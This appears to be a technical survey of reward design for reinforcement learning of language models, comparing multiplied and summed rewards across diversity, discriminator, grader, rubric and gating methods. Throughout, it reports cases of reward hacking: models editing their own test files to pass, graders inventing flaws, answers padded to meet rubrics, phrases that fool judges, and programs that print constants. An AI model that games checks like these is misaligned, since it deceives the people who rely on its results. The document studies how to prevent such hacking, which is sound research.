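An ordinary answer with a score of 2 and a diversity of 0.5 has the same product, 1, as an unusual answer with a score of 1 and a diversity of 1. Adding 3 to both scores changes the products to 2.5 and 4, so the unusual answer gets the higher reward. Subtracting 3 from the original scores changes the products to −0.5 and −2, so the ordinary answer gets the higher reward, because a negative score multiplied by a higher diversity gives a lower product.

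For small differences within a group, the product behaves like the sum

quality + w × diversity, with w = mean quality / mean diversity

so there is a weight, and it moves. It grows as the policy's scores rise during training, which nobody asked for. It also grows when the answers become more alike, which is useful, since the pressure for variety then increases when variety is scarce.

The range of the diversity factor also matters. If the factor were 0.5 + 0.5D, which runs from 0.5 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, the ordinary good answers in the group of five would have an advantage of +0.04 instead of −0.04, so training would encourage them again. The bad answer's advantage would fall to −0.36.

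Albalak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with two such products and got opposite results. One was DARLING, with the raw reward-model score. The other, DGRPO, first passes the score through a sigmoid centred on −5, and measures diversity as the average distance between embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning. They sampled 64 answers per prompt:

| Training | Quality, out of 100 | Different answers, out of 64 |
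|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 18.1 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 20.5 |
| DGRPO | 87.5 | 37.1 |

The shape of the quality factor could explain this. The sigmoid is 0.993 at a score of 0, so raising the score from 0 to 5 increases the reward by less than 1%, and nearly all remaining differences in reward come from diversity. With the raw score, going from 1 to 5 multiplies the reward by five. The comparison isn't clean, because the diversity measures differ and DARLING trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) while DGRPO trained for two. Still, the results were very different even though neither product had an explicit weight.

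### A reward that changes with the policy

An answer's diversity score depends on the policy's other completions, so the same answer receives less reward as it becomes more common. The derivation of the policy gradient assumes that the reward does not depend on the policy's parameters, but this reward does, through those other completions. GX-Chen and colleagues identify two resulting problems.

First, the average reward can be higher for a worse policy than for a better one. If a prompt has one right answer and k of n completions give it, while the wrong answers all differ from it, the group's total reward is k(n − k)/(n − 1). With eight completions, four right answers give a total of 2.29, seven give 1 and eight give 0. Second, the standard update doesn't account for how making one completion more likely changes the diversity scores of the others, so it doesn't follow the true gradient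 of that average.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that optimisation is forced towards the half-right policy. That seems too strong for DARLING as trained, because the second problem, the missing part of the gradient, partly cancels the first. The advantage compares completions only within a group, where a right answer never scores below a wrong one, so the share of right answers keeps growing. Omitting part of the gradient helps here because that part would credit each completion with the quality of the answers it differs from, and so would reward a wrong answer for making the right ones look distinctive. However, the average training reward falls as accuracy rises past one half, so it can no longer be used to measure progress.

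Graded quality scores cause a more lasting problem. Suppose a policy can give only two answers, A and B, which differ in meaning. The expected diversity score of A is then the probability of B, and the other way round. Training stops favouring either one when

quality of A × probability of B = quality of B × probability of A

so the probabilities settle in proportion to quality. Two equally good answers end up at half each, which is what DARLING is for. But with qualities of 0.8 and 0.2, the bad answer keeps a fifth of the probability. If every score were 1 higher, it would keep two fifths. The arbitrary zero point of the reward model therefore helps decide how often the trained model gives bad answers.

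### MoDA: a diversity bonus behind a quality gate

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which deals with bad answers more directly. It is also meant to let one model give either varied or consistent answers. During training, the system prompt contains "You are Role 1", "You are Role 2" and so on up to six, and the group for each prompt has one completion per role. The roles have no descriptions, so any specialisation has to come from the reward. After training, leaving out the role gives an ordinary single answer.

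The reward is a sum with a gate inside it:

quality term + 100 × gate × distance + penalties

MoDA measures each completion's distance to the nearest other completion in the group. An average distance, like DARLING's, still gives near-duplicates some credit for differing from an outlier, while the nearest distance gives them almost none. The gate is 1 if the completion's reward-model score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold, MoDA scores five answers to the same prompt from the untrained model, takes the lowest score, and adds a fraction of the gap between the mean and highest scores. The quality term is positive above the threshold and negative below it, and levels off in both directions. The penalties cover excess length, switching language and mentioning the role.

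*Forty Shades of Blue* tests the gate by comparing MoDA with ungated sums at three diversity weights. Accuracy is the average over seven general benchmarks, and diversity is the mean embedding distance between answers to open-ended prompts.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy without a role | Accuracy with roles | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, roles in the prompt only | 62.9 | 56.6 | 0.145 |
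| Sum, weight 1 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 0.204 |
| Sum, weight 10 | 64.5 | 5.7 | 0.976 |
| Sum, weight 100 | 61.6 | 5.4 | 0.970 |
| MoDA, weight 100 | 73.2 | 71.6 | 0.257 |

The ungated sum is fragile. At a weight of 10, the answers are almost unrelated to each other and nearly all wrong. With the gate, a completion below the threshold gets no diversity bonus, whatever the weight.

*Forty Shades of Blue* concludes that the gate makes the reward less sensitive to the weight, but tests MoDA at only one weight. The summed reward's results change completely between weights of 1 and 10, and a weight of 2 or 3 might have come close to MoDA's diversity of 0.257. The weight still matters among completions that pass the gate. The hyperparameters list a "thresholding base reward" of 0.5. If that is the limit of the quality term, a difference of 0.01 in distance changes the reward as much as going from the worst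 quality to the best. The penalties also needed tuning. For another model, GLM-4-9B, the weight on language switching had to rise from 0.1 to 10 or 100 (the paper gives both figures).

The numbered roles contributed less than the reward did. A version trained with "You are Role 1" for every completion reached a diversity of 0.239 and an accuracy of 69.9% with the role in the prompt, not far below the full method.

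After longer training, MoDA's diversity reached 0.482, compared with 0.203 for DARLING on the same data. Its accuracy was about 10 points above the untrained model's, but two of the seven benchmarks accounted for more than four fifths of that gain. With Qwen3's thinking mode on, diversity rose from 0.136 to 0.909, but accuracy rose by only 1 point and the quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39. A diversity score that high means answers to the same question have little in common. The gate requires only that the reward model score an answer about as high as the untrained model's weaker ones. In one published example, the prompt asks for a random reply to the chess opening 1. b3, and Role 4 gives a second move for White even though it is Black's turn.

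## Factors scored by another model: VARL, DeepSeekMath-V2 and rubric groups

TEMPO and GR³ multiply the task reward by factors that a short program can compute, such as a word count. For qualities that such a program can't assess, such as whether a bug fix looks like a programmer's work or whether a criticism of a proof is fair, developers sometimes use a second model's score as a factor. The second model makes mistakes, which the policy may learn to exploit.

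### Tests multiplied by a discriminator

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, introduce VARL, which multiplies a correctness check by the output of a discriminator. This is a model that learns to tell example solutions, or demonstrations, from the policy's own output. The reward for a completion y to a prompt x is

C(y) × D(φ(y), x)

where C is 1 if y passes the check and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that y is a demonstration. The function φ selects what the discriminator sees. In bug fixing it removes the reasoning and leaves the code. In story writing it produces a summary of plot, style and tone, because a discriminator that read whole stories relied on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short.

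The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy. An ideal discriminator would output D = ρ / (ρ + π), where ρ is the frequency of an output among the demonstrations and π is its frequency in the policy. An output therefore loses value when the policy overuses it, as in DARLING, but here overuse is measured against the demonstrations' distribution. A policy that matches this distribution exactly gets D = 0.5. Damani and colleagues use D itself as the factor because some alternatives, such as the log-odds log(D / (1 − D)), can be negative. A correct but machine-like answer would then score below a wrong answer, which gets 0.

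The VARL paper compared the product with a sum, C + D, on two tasks. In countdown code, the model must combine three or four integers to reach a target. It returns a solution file and a test file, and it is supposed to leave the test file unchanged. The training reward runs the returned tests, so the model can also pass by editing them. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained first by imitation and then on the test reward alone, cheated this way more than 96% of the time. With VARL, it cheated 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The sum did much worse than the product because it still rewarded hacked solutions. In bug fixing, the sum and the product performed about equally well.

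A numerical example shows why the sum fails in countdown code. Suppose the discriminator gives honest work 0.5 and a hack 0.02:

| Completion | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, correct | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Hacked tests | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Honest, wrong | 0.50 | 0 |

Both rewards rank the three outcomes in the same order, but they can give different strategies the higher average, because a hack always passes and an honest attempt often fails. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, they average 0.70 under the sum, less than the hack's 1.02. Under the product they average 0.10, five times the hack's reward. Honest attempts have the higher average when their success rate is above 52% under the sum, or above 4% under the product.

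In bug fixing, the shortcut is to rewrite the program from scratch. Training on tests alone led to such rewrites, but accuracy was only slightly higher than VARL's 65%. Since rewriting offers little extra reliability, the discriminator's higher scores for small edits can be enough to discourage it even when the rewards are added instead of multiplied. Damani and colleagues add that the discriminator's signal is smoother on this task, because edits can resemble human ones to varying degrees.

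They favour the product because it puts correctness first and needs no weight. In countdown code, however, the product helped because it let the discriminator overrule a faulty correctness check. They tested the sum only at equal weights. In the example, a weight above 1.7 on the discriminator would make honest attempts worthwhile at a 20% success rate. But it would also raise the reward for wrong answers that look right, and training on the discriminator alone barely improved accuracy.

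A tenth of the countdown demonstrations, which came from OpenAI's o4-mini, contained hacks, so an ideal discriminator would not penalise a policy that hacked equally often. In practice, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to almost nothing, probably because the discriminator had learned to detect it. Damani and colleagues do not claim that this will always happen.

### A proof grader that must justify its score

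*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to write mathematical proofs and another to grade them, and used a learned factor to train the grader. Experts first gave each proof in a set a score of 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fatally flawed. The grader lists a proof's flaws and then scores it. The grader's first reward was the product of a format check and 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the grader's score and s is the expert's.

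This reward left a loophole. A grader could give a bad proof the right score, invent the flaws and still earn full marks. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, on expert ratings of the first one's analyses. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The grader's reward became

format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier score

so a correct score with invented flaws can now earn nothing. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. However, the meta-verifier measured this improvement, and the grader had trained to please it. Independent ratings by experts would be better evidence. Shao and colleagues also report no comparison with a sum.

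The proof writer has to grade its own work after each proof, and its reward mixes a sum with products:

format × [0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier score]

Here s′ is the score the writer gives itself and s is the grader's. The possible rewards include:

| Proof and self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Complete, recognised as complete | 1.00 |
| Complete, worthless self-assessment | 0.76 |
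| Minor errors, reported faithfully | 0.62 |
| Minor errors, worthless self-assessment | 0.38 |
| Fatal error, admitted and explained | 0.24 |
| Fatal error, called complete | 0 |

A worse proof can never score higher overall than a better one, because the self-assessment adds at most 0.24 and each step in the proof score adds 0.38. Multiplying the two scores instead would give a proof with a fatal error 0, whether or not the self-assessment reported the error. With addition, a group of failed proofs still trains the proof-writing model to assess its work honestly. Sums rank wrong answers by a secondary score, which is usually a weakness but is useful when that score measures whether the model reports its own failures.

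The sum creates an incentive to give up on very hard problems. If a serious attempt succeeds 5% of the time and the writer identifies only half of its failures, the expected reward is about 0.16, compared with 0.24 for a proof with an obvious, admitted gap. Shao and colleagues do not report that the writer gave up in this way.

Before this training, the writer tended to rate its proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws. Afterwards, when it made 32 attempts at each of a set of olympiad problems, the proofs it rated highest scored well above the average attempt. However, the scores came from the project's own grader, and no experiment separates the effect of this reward from the rest of the training.

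### When easy criteria make up for a critical one

For open-ended tasks, developers often write a rubric, a checklist of criteria for each prompt. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of these marks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how this can fail in medical advice. A response can get as much reward for naming a relevant test or reminding the patient to drink water as for correctly deciding whether the case is an emergency, which is much harder.

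The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts whose rubrics typically had 20 to 30 criteria. It then measured rubric score and appropriateness on the HealthBench benchmark. The rubric score uses criteria specific to each question, like those in training. Appropriateness uses separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training on the weighted sum raised the rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria.

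The incentive existed before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to name a checklist item without discussing it, the reward rose by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points.

The remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, called dimensions, which roughly follow the stages of a consultation. A dimension scores 1 if the response meets all its criteria and does not trigger its failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, and 0 otherwise. Each dimension's score is therefore a product of 0-or-1 factors, and the reward is the weighted average of these scores. If a dimension has five criteria and the policy meets each of the first four half the time, independently, then meeting the fifth completes the dimension in only one of 16 attempts on average.

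| Training reward | Appropriateness | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original wording, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |
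| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Either shortening the answers by 42% or raising the weight of the critical criteria recovered almost none of it. These comparisons are good evidence that rewarding each criterion separately causes much of the loss.

They are weaker evidence for multiplication. Partial credit for each dimension worked as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single overall mark from 1 to 10. In practice ProRubric doesn't multiply separate verdicts either, because the judge gives one verdict for a whole dimension. The single-dimension version also shows a drawback of a strict rule, since about two thirds of its GRPO groups had identical rewards.

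The content of the rubric matters too. Adding one fixed criterion to the weighted sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. It required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. However, this closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test. In science, where the criteria require derivations, grouping the criteria as originally worded recovered little, and ProRubric's rewritten dimensions did better.

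ProRubric still leaves the model's appropriateness score well below its level before training. It adds up the scores for its dimensions, so a policy can still make up for a failure in one by padding another. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Supervised training on example answers scored much higher on appropriateness, at 66.3, with about the same rubric score as ProRubric. Each example was the answer with the highest rubric score out of six. A rubric can therefore be good enough to choose among ordinary answers and still be a poor target for reinforcement learning. However, the supervised model lost accuracy on medical and scientific exam questions.

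### How judge errors multiply

Suppose m judges each check one property of an answer and multiply their 0-or-1 verdicts. If each wrongly rejects a good property with probability e, independently of the others, a fully good answer survives with probability (1 − e)^m:

| Factors | e = 0.05 | e = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 86% | 73% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% |

With five factors and a 10% error rate on each, about four in ten good answers receive zero reward. This does the most harm when good answers are rare. If one answer in ten is good, a GRPO group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one good answer, but only a 39% chance of containing one that passes all five judges.

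Real judges can be this unreliable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a weak rubric judge that wrongly rejected 6.8% of medical criteria and wrongly accepted 10.3%. If wrong rejections occurred independently at that 6.8% rate, a perfect answer would have a 17% chance of passing all of 25 criteria and a 70% chance of passing all of five, which is a practical reason to multiply within small groups.

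However, errors are not fully independent. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, measured a trained judge that was right on 95.0% of individual criteria and on every criterion for 87.3% of answers. Answers had 3.15 criteria on average, so independent errors would give about 85%. Before training, the same judge was right on 71.7% of criteria and on every criterion for 51.9% of answers, while independent errors would give only 35%. Its mistakes tended to fall on the same answers, so the formula overstates the loss.

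False acceptances also count. Let f be the probability that a judge accepts a property that is missing. An answer that fails one of m factors passes with probability f(1 − e)^(m−1), and the gap between its chance and a good answer's is

(1 − e)^(m−1) × (1 − e − f)

The second term, usually called J, is the value for a single judge. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that with 0-or-1 rewards, GRPO learns in the right direction when J is positive and in the wrong direction when it is negative. Extra factors shrink the gap but cannot make it negative, so random errors in a product should slow learning without reversing it. With a fixed training budget, slower learning can still mean a worse final model.

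The product handles these errors slightly better than a sum when bad answers fail a single critical factor, but the sum does better when they fail several. Suppose there are five factors with e = f = 0.10, and a large group in which half the answers are good and half fail one factor. Without judge errors, the advantage of a good answer is on average 2 higher than that of a bad one under either reward. With errors, the difference falls to 1.12 under the product and 1.02 under an equally weighted sum. If the bad answers fail three factors instead, the difference is 1.29 under the product and 1.75 under the sum.

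Multiplying the factors also reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, which seem to do less harm. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) added random errors to the rewards of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered the model's average score from 48.4 to 47.8, while accepting 10% of wrong ones lowered it to 46.8.

### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

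These calculations treat errors as random, but a policy can learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi find that errors the policy can exploit matter more than the average error rate. In one study they cite, a judge tended to accept answers that opened with a generic phrase, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

Multiplication protects against this only if the factors fail in different ways. An answer that fools VARL's discriminator still has to pass the tests. If one model judges all five factors, a phrase that fools it may raise all five scores. Using several different models adds limited protection, because Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges provide only about two independent votes.

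High accuracy on ordinary answers can hide the problem. In Yu and colleagues' system, the judge extracts a value such as a date from the answer without being given the correct value, and a program compares the two. The system was 95.0% accurate on ordinary answers but wrongly accepted 18.0% of criteria on answers designed to attack the judge. Removing the program barely changed accuracy on ordinary answers but raised false acceptances on the attacks to 21.2%.

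The medical experiments show a similar drift. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared a judge from the same family as the training judge with one from outside it. Before training, 27.5% of the physician criteria were accepted by the first judge but rejected by the second. After training on the weighted sum, that share rose to 44–46%. An error rate measured before training may therefore underestimate the rate after training.

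### Fewer vetoes, and what a floor gives back

Letting fewer criteria veto an answer can limit false rejections. Yu and colleagues multiply a weighted sum by a hard gate that closes if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so a single partial mark only lowers the sum. *V-Rubrics* (2026) gives a veto only to confirmed violations of listed pitfalls. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a probabilistic model to make the credit for each criterion depend on related criteria, which is softer than an all-or-nothing group.

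Taking the minimum of graded scores avoids the compounding. Five scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.59, but their minimum is 0.9. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the lowest of several assessments for each criterion before adding up the criteria. With a minimum, one mistaken low score can still decide the result, and only improving the weakest assessment earns credit.

Floors are a more direct remedy. If each of the five factors falls to a floor instead of zero, a wrongly rejected answer keeps some reward, but so does a rightly rejected one. These are the average rewards at e = f = 0.10, with the same half-and-half group as before for the last column:

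| Floor | Good answer | Answer failing one factor | Difference | Difference in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 1.12 |

A floor of 0.2 adds 0.07 to the good answer's reward and about 0.13 to the failing one's. A floor of 0.5 adds 0.18 and 0.38. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage of the good answer over the failing one hardly changes. A floor still preserves differences in task reward, as in TEMPO, but it applies to mistaken and correct rejections alike.

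That makes a floor risky when the factor is meant to stop cheating. In the countdown example, a floor of 0.2 on VARL's discriminator would raise the reward for a detected hack from 0.02 to 0.20. Honest attempts that succeed one time in five would still average 0.10, so hacking would again get a higher reward.

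## TAG: secondary rewards that count only when the main one is earned

A floor on VARL's discriminator is risky because a policy can fake the test results. When the task reward is hard to fake, a floor on the secondary factor is much safer, and the danger comes from a floor on the task reward. An example is Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), which Li and colleagues introduced in *Multi-Reward Hacking* in October 2026. TAG gives credit for an auxiliary reward such as brevity only to completions that also earn the task reward.

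### A shortcut and an honest attempt

Li and colleagues start with a simplified model of one prompt and two rewards, each 0 or 1. P is the task reward, such as correctness, and A is the auxiliary reward. The policy chooses between a shortcut, an attempt at the task and a null action that earns nothing. These are the probabilities of each outcome:

| Action | Both rewards | A only | P only | Neither |
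|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The parameter η, the compatibility of the two rewards, is the chance that a completion earns both. ρ is the chance that an attempt earns the task reward when it does not earn both. The shortcut always earns A, but an attempt can earn neither reward.

Let f(P, A) be the combined reward. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO drives the probability of the shortcut to 1 whenever η and ρ are below 1 and f meets three conditions. It must treat the two rewards alike, so that f(1,0) = f(0,1), it must never fall when a completion earns more, and it must pay more for one success than for none. The result holds even if the policy starts out strongly preferring the attempt. The difference in expected reward is

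shortcut − attempt = (1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (f(1,0) − f(0,0))

With probability η, both actions earn f(1,1). The rest of the time, the shortcut always produces one success, while the attempt produces one with probability ρ and none otherwise. If η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, the attempt earns the task reward 91% of the time and the shortcut 10%. But if the two rewards are simply added, the shortcut averages 1.10 and the attempt 1.01.

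The proof compares advantages rather than expected rewards, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards and so does not follow expected reward exactly. With the rest of the group held fixed, raising a completion's reward never lowers its advantage, so the more reliable action has the higher average advantage.

The theorem describes the average update for one prompt and the eventual outcome, which may take many steps to reach. In an exact calculation with the values above, the attempt's probability rose at first, and the shortcut's probability took 10,235 steps to reach 99%.

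### Which factor should have the floor

Li and colleagues do not apply the model to products with floors, but the consequences can be derived from it. A strict product is 1 when both components succeed and 0 otherwise, so the theorem does not cover it. Both actions have the same reward distribution, with mean η. The product therefore does not favor the attempt, and training reinforces whichever action the policy already uses more. If no completion can earn both rewards, every completion scores 0 and there is no training signal.

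Suppose instead that both factors have a floor c, so each is 1 when the completion earns that reward and c otherwise. The combined reward is 1 for two successes, c for one and c² for none. Because c² is less than c for any floor between 0 and 1, all the theorem's conditions hold and the shortcut wins. A tiny floor does not help much under GRPO, because in a group where no completion earns both rewards, the combined rewards are only c and c², and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages at c = 0.01 as at c = 0.5.

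With a floor on the auxiliary factor alone, a failed task earns 0, a task success without the auxiliary reward earns c, and both together earn 1. The attempt now has the higher expected reward, by (1 − η)ρc. With a floor on the task factor alone, the shortcut leads by (1 − η)c. The table gives the expected rewards for η = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and a floor of 0.2:

| Floor on | Shortcut | Attempt |
|---|---|---|
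| Neither factor | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both factors | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Auxiliary factor only | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Task factor only | 0.28 | 0.10 |

If the task factor has a floor a and the auxiliary factor a floor b, the attempt has the higher expected reward when

ρ > [a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Equal floors would require a success rate above 1, which is impossible. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, a success rate of about 5% is enough. Under GRPO, however, the shortcut gets a full-sized positive advantage in a group where every attempt fails, however small a is, so the safe floor for the task factor is zero.

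A task reward can also have an unintended floor. In TEMPO's legal task, a model that always answers 50% gets three quarters of the maximum task reward and can earn the rest of its reward from the gates.

### TAG's formula

With one auxiliary reward, TAG's reward is

P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets how much the auxiliary reward matters. When both rewards are 0 or 1, this is exactly the product with a floor of 1/(1 + λ) on the auxiliary factor. It is also the conditional reward P + λPA divided by a constant, which makes no difference to GRPO. The experiments mostly use λ = 1, a floor of 0.5.

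If A is graded, the auxiliary factor rises linearly from the floor to 1. At λ = 4 it is 0.2 + 0.8A, the same form as the alternative to TEMPO's coverage gate that rewards every citation. TAG adds multiple auxiliary rewards inside this one factor, so small shortfalls do not compound as they do across TEMPO's three gates.

Li and colleagues prove that under TAG, GRPO converges to the attempt from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. A completion that earns only the auxiliary reward scores 0, the lowest possible reward, so it can never have a positive advantage. The proof covers only 0-or-1 rewards. With a graded task reward, a worse answer can still outrank a better one if the better answer's task reward is less than 1/c times the worse one's.

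### Short answers and negative answers

The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. One setting gave the auxiliary reward to responses under 200 tokens, which can also be correct. The other gave it to responses with a negative final answer, to imitate a flaw in a grader. The correct answer is negative for only about 5% of the problems.

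The baselines include a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the auxiliary weight during training to meet a constraint, and *MO-GRPO* (2025), which normalises each reward separately before adding them. The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems that a model solves at least once in four tries. The figures in brackets are the mean length in tokens or the share of negative answers.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
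|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.140 (479) | 0.140 (1%) | 0.076 (497) | 0.076 (1%) |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 (328) | 0.481 (4%) | 0.634 (310) | 0.634 (4%) |
| Equal sum | 0.138 (9) | 0.026 (100%) | 0.220 (9) | 0.041 (100%) |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 (40) | 0.040 (100%) | 0.213 (9) | 0.616 (4%) |
| Strict product | 0.142 (9) | 0.387 (4%) | 0.219 (9) | 0.051 (76%) |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 (9) | 0.035 (100%) | 0.222 (9) | 0.040 (92%) |
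| MO-GRPO | 0.151 (9) | 0.033 (100%) | 0.217 (9) | 0.021 (100%) |
| TAG | 0.453 (220) | 0.494 (3%) | 0.581 (175) | 0.632 (4%) |

With the brevity reward, TAG reached 0.581 on Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.220 for the sum. Its answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone, and its pass@4 was 5 points lower. Under the sum, both models wrote only a guessed number in the answer template. In the negative setting, the 1.7B model wrote a sentence of pseudo-reasoning and then answered with a negative constant.

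Wrong answers still got shorter under TAG. In the 1.7B model, 39% of answers were short and wrong after TAG training, compared with 7% after training on correctness alone. Wrong answers earn nothing, so the model probably learned to be brief from its correct answers and carried this over to the others.

### What happened to the strict product

Li and colleagues call the strict product an AND rule and compute it as the minimum of the two rewards, which is equivalent when both are 0 or 1. Trained under this rule with the brevity reward, both models collapsed to nine-token guesses. The simplified model predicts no preference between the shortcut and the attempt, because it assumes that they earn both rewards equally often. In practice, the guesses were right 12.5% of the time for the 1.7B model and 20.5% for the 4B model. Models trained on correctness alone gave answers that were both short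 and right only 4.3% and 11.8% of the time, so guessing earned more than their usual way of solving problems.

But guessing was not the best policy even under the strict product. The models trained with TAG gave short, correct answers 16.4% and 33.2% of the time, so they would have earned more under the strict product than the models trained on it. The floor probably explains the difference, because TAG gives half the reward for a long correct answer and the strict product gives none. A policy trained with TAG can therefore learn to solve the problem first and shorten the solution later.

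In the negative setting, the strict product gives no signal on the 95% of problems whose answer isn't negative. The 1.7B model learned some mathematics from the remaining 5%, but the 4B model learned to give negative answers, which the reward didn't discourage on the other 95%.

No experiment tested a product with the same floor on both factors, but the equal sum is nearly equivalent in the negative setting. On a problem whose answer isn't negative, a completion can earn at most one of the two rewards. Each group then has at most two reward levels, so GRPO computes the same advantages from a sum as from a product with any shared floor. The collapse under the sum is therefore strong evidence against a shared floor, at least when the rewards conflict.

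### Smaller weights and other remedies

Lowering the auxiliary weight did not work reliably. In the negative setting, Li and colleagues trained the 1.7B model with auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5, and every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers. For the 4B model, a weight of 0.1 was safe in that setting but not with the brevity reward.

One reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives the shortcut a full-sized advantage at any auxiliary weight when no completion in the group earns the task reward. In exact calculations with incompatible rewards and a 30% success rate, GRPO learned to attempt the task only when the auxiliary weight was below about a fifth of the task weight. When training started from a policy that favoured the shortcut, GRPO still learned the shortcut with an auxiliary weight of a thousandth of the task weight.

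Without the division, any weight ratio below the success rate favours the attempt in the simplified model. Li and colleagues tested undivided advantages only with equal weights, and those runs also collapsed. A run with a small weight and no division would have been a useful comparison.

The Lagrangian baseline raises the auxiliary weight until at least half of completions earn the auxiliary reward, then lowers it. In the negative setting, a model can't meet that target without giving wrong answers. In the more informative brevity runs, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps of passing the target, leaving correctness as the only reward, yet both models still ended with nine-token guesses. A policy that has stopped reasoning produces few reasoned answers for the correctness reward to reinforce. A constraint that required correctness and maximised brevity would be closer to TAG's ranking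 of the two rewards, but none of the baselines used one.

Adding a KL penalty on drift from the original model did not help training on the summed reward either. At a strength of 0.01 the collapse was as bad as before, and at 1 the models barely learned. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found less reward hacking when training randomly left out about 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria. Li and colleagues adapted this method by dropping the auxiliary reward from half of the groups, but this avoided collapse only for the 4B model in the negative setting. In the other half, the auxiliary reward still favored the shortcut.

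### Programs and other models

On programming problems, the task reward required a program to pass every test. The auxiliary reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs do, or in under 3 milliseconds, which none do. The table gives pass@4:

| Training reward | 1.7B, 60 ms | 1.7B, 3 ms | 4B, 60 ms | 4B, 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
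| Correctness alone | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Equal sum | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| TAG | 0.355 | 0.335 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

When trained on the summed reward, the 1.7B model wrote programs that printed a constant without reading the input. TAG kept the accuracy of correctness-only training but made programs only modestly faster. With the 60-millisecond reward, average running time fell by 14% for the 1.7B model and 11% for the 4B model. With TAG, 21.5% of the 4B model's programs were correct and faster than the human reference solution, only slightly more than the 20.1% with the summed reward. Neither programming setting included a product baseline.

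Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in the negative setting. Pass@4 was about 0.08 under the sum and 0.94 under TAG, which was equal to correctness-only training or at most a point higher. Rewarding brevity reduced accuracy more. Both models reached 76.6% accuracy when trained on correctness alone, but 65.7% and 62.7% under TAG with a 128-token target. The strict product did not collapse here, because the models learned to reason within 128 tokens, and it reached between 55% and 62% accuracy. Whether a strict product works seems to depend on how easily the policy can find answers that satisfy both rewards.

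For Qwen3-30B-A3B in the negative setting, accuracy with the summed reward matched accuracy with the correctness reward alone for most of the run, then fell to 4.4%. A shorter experiment could have missed this drop. TAG ended at 71.1%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone.

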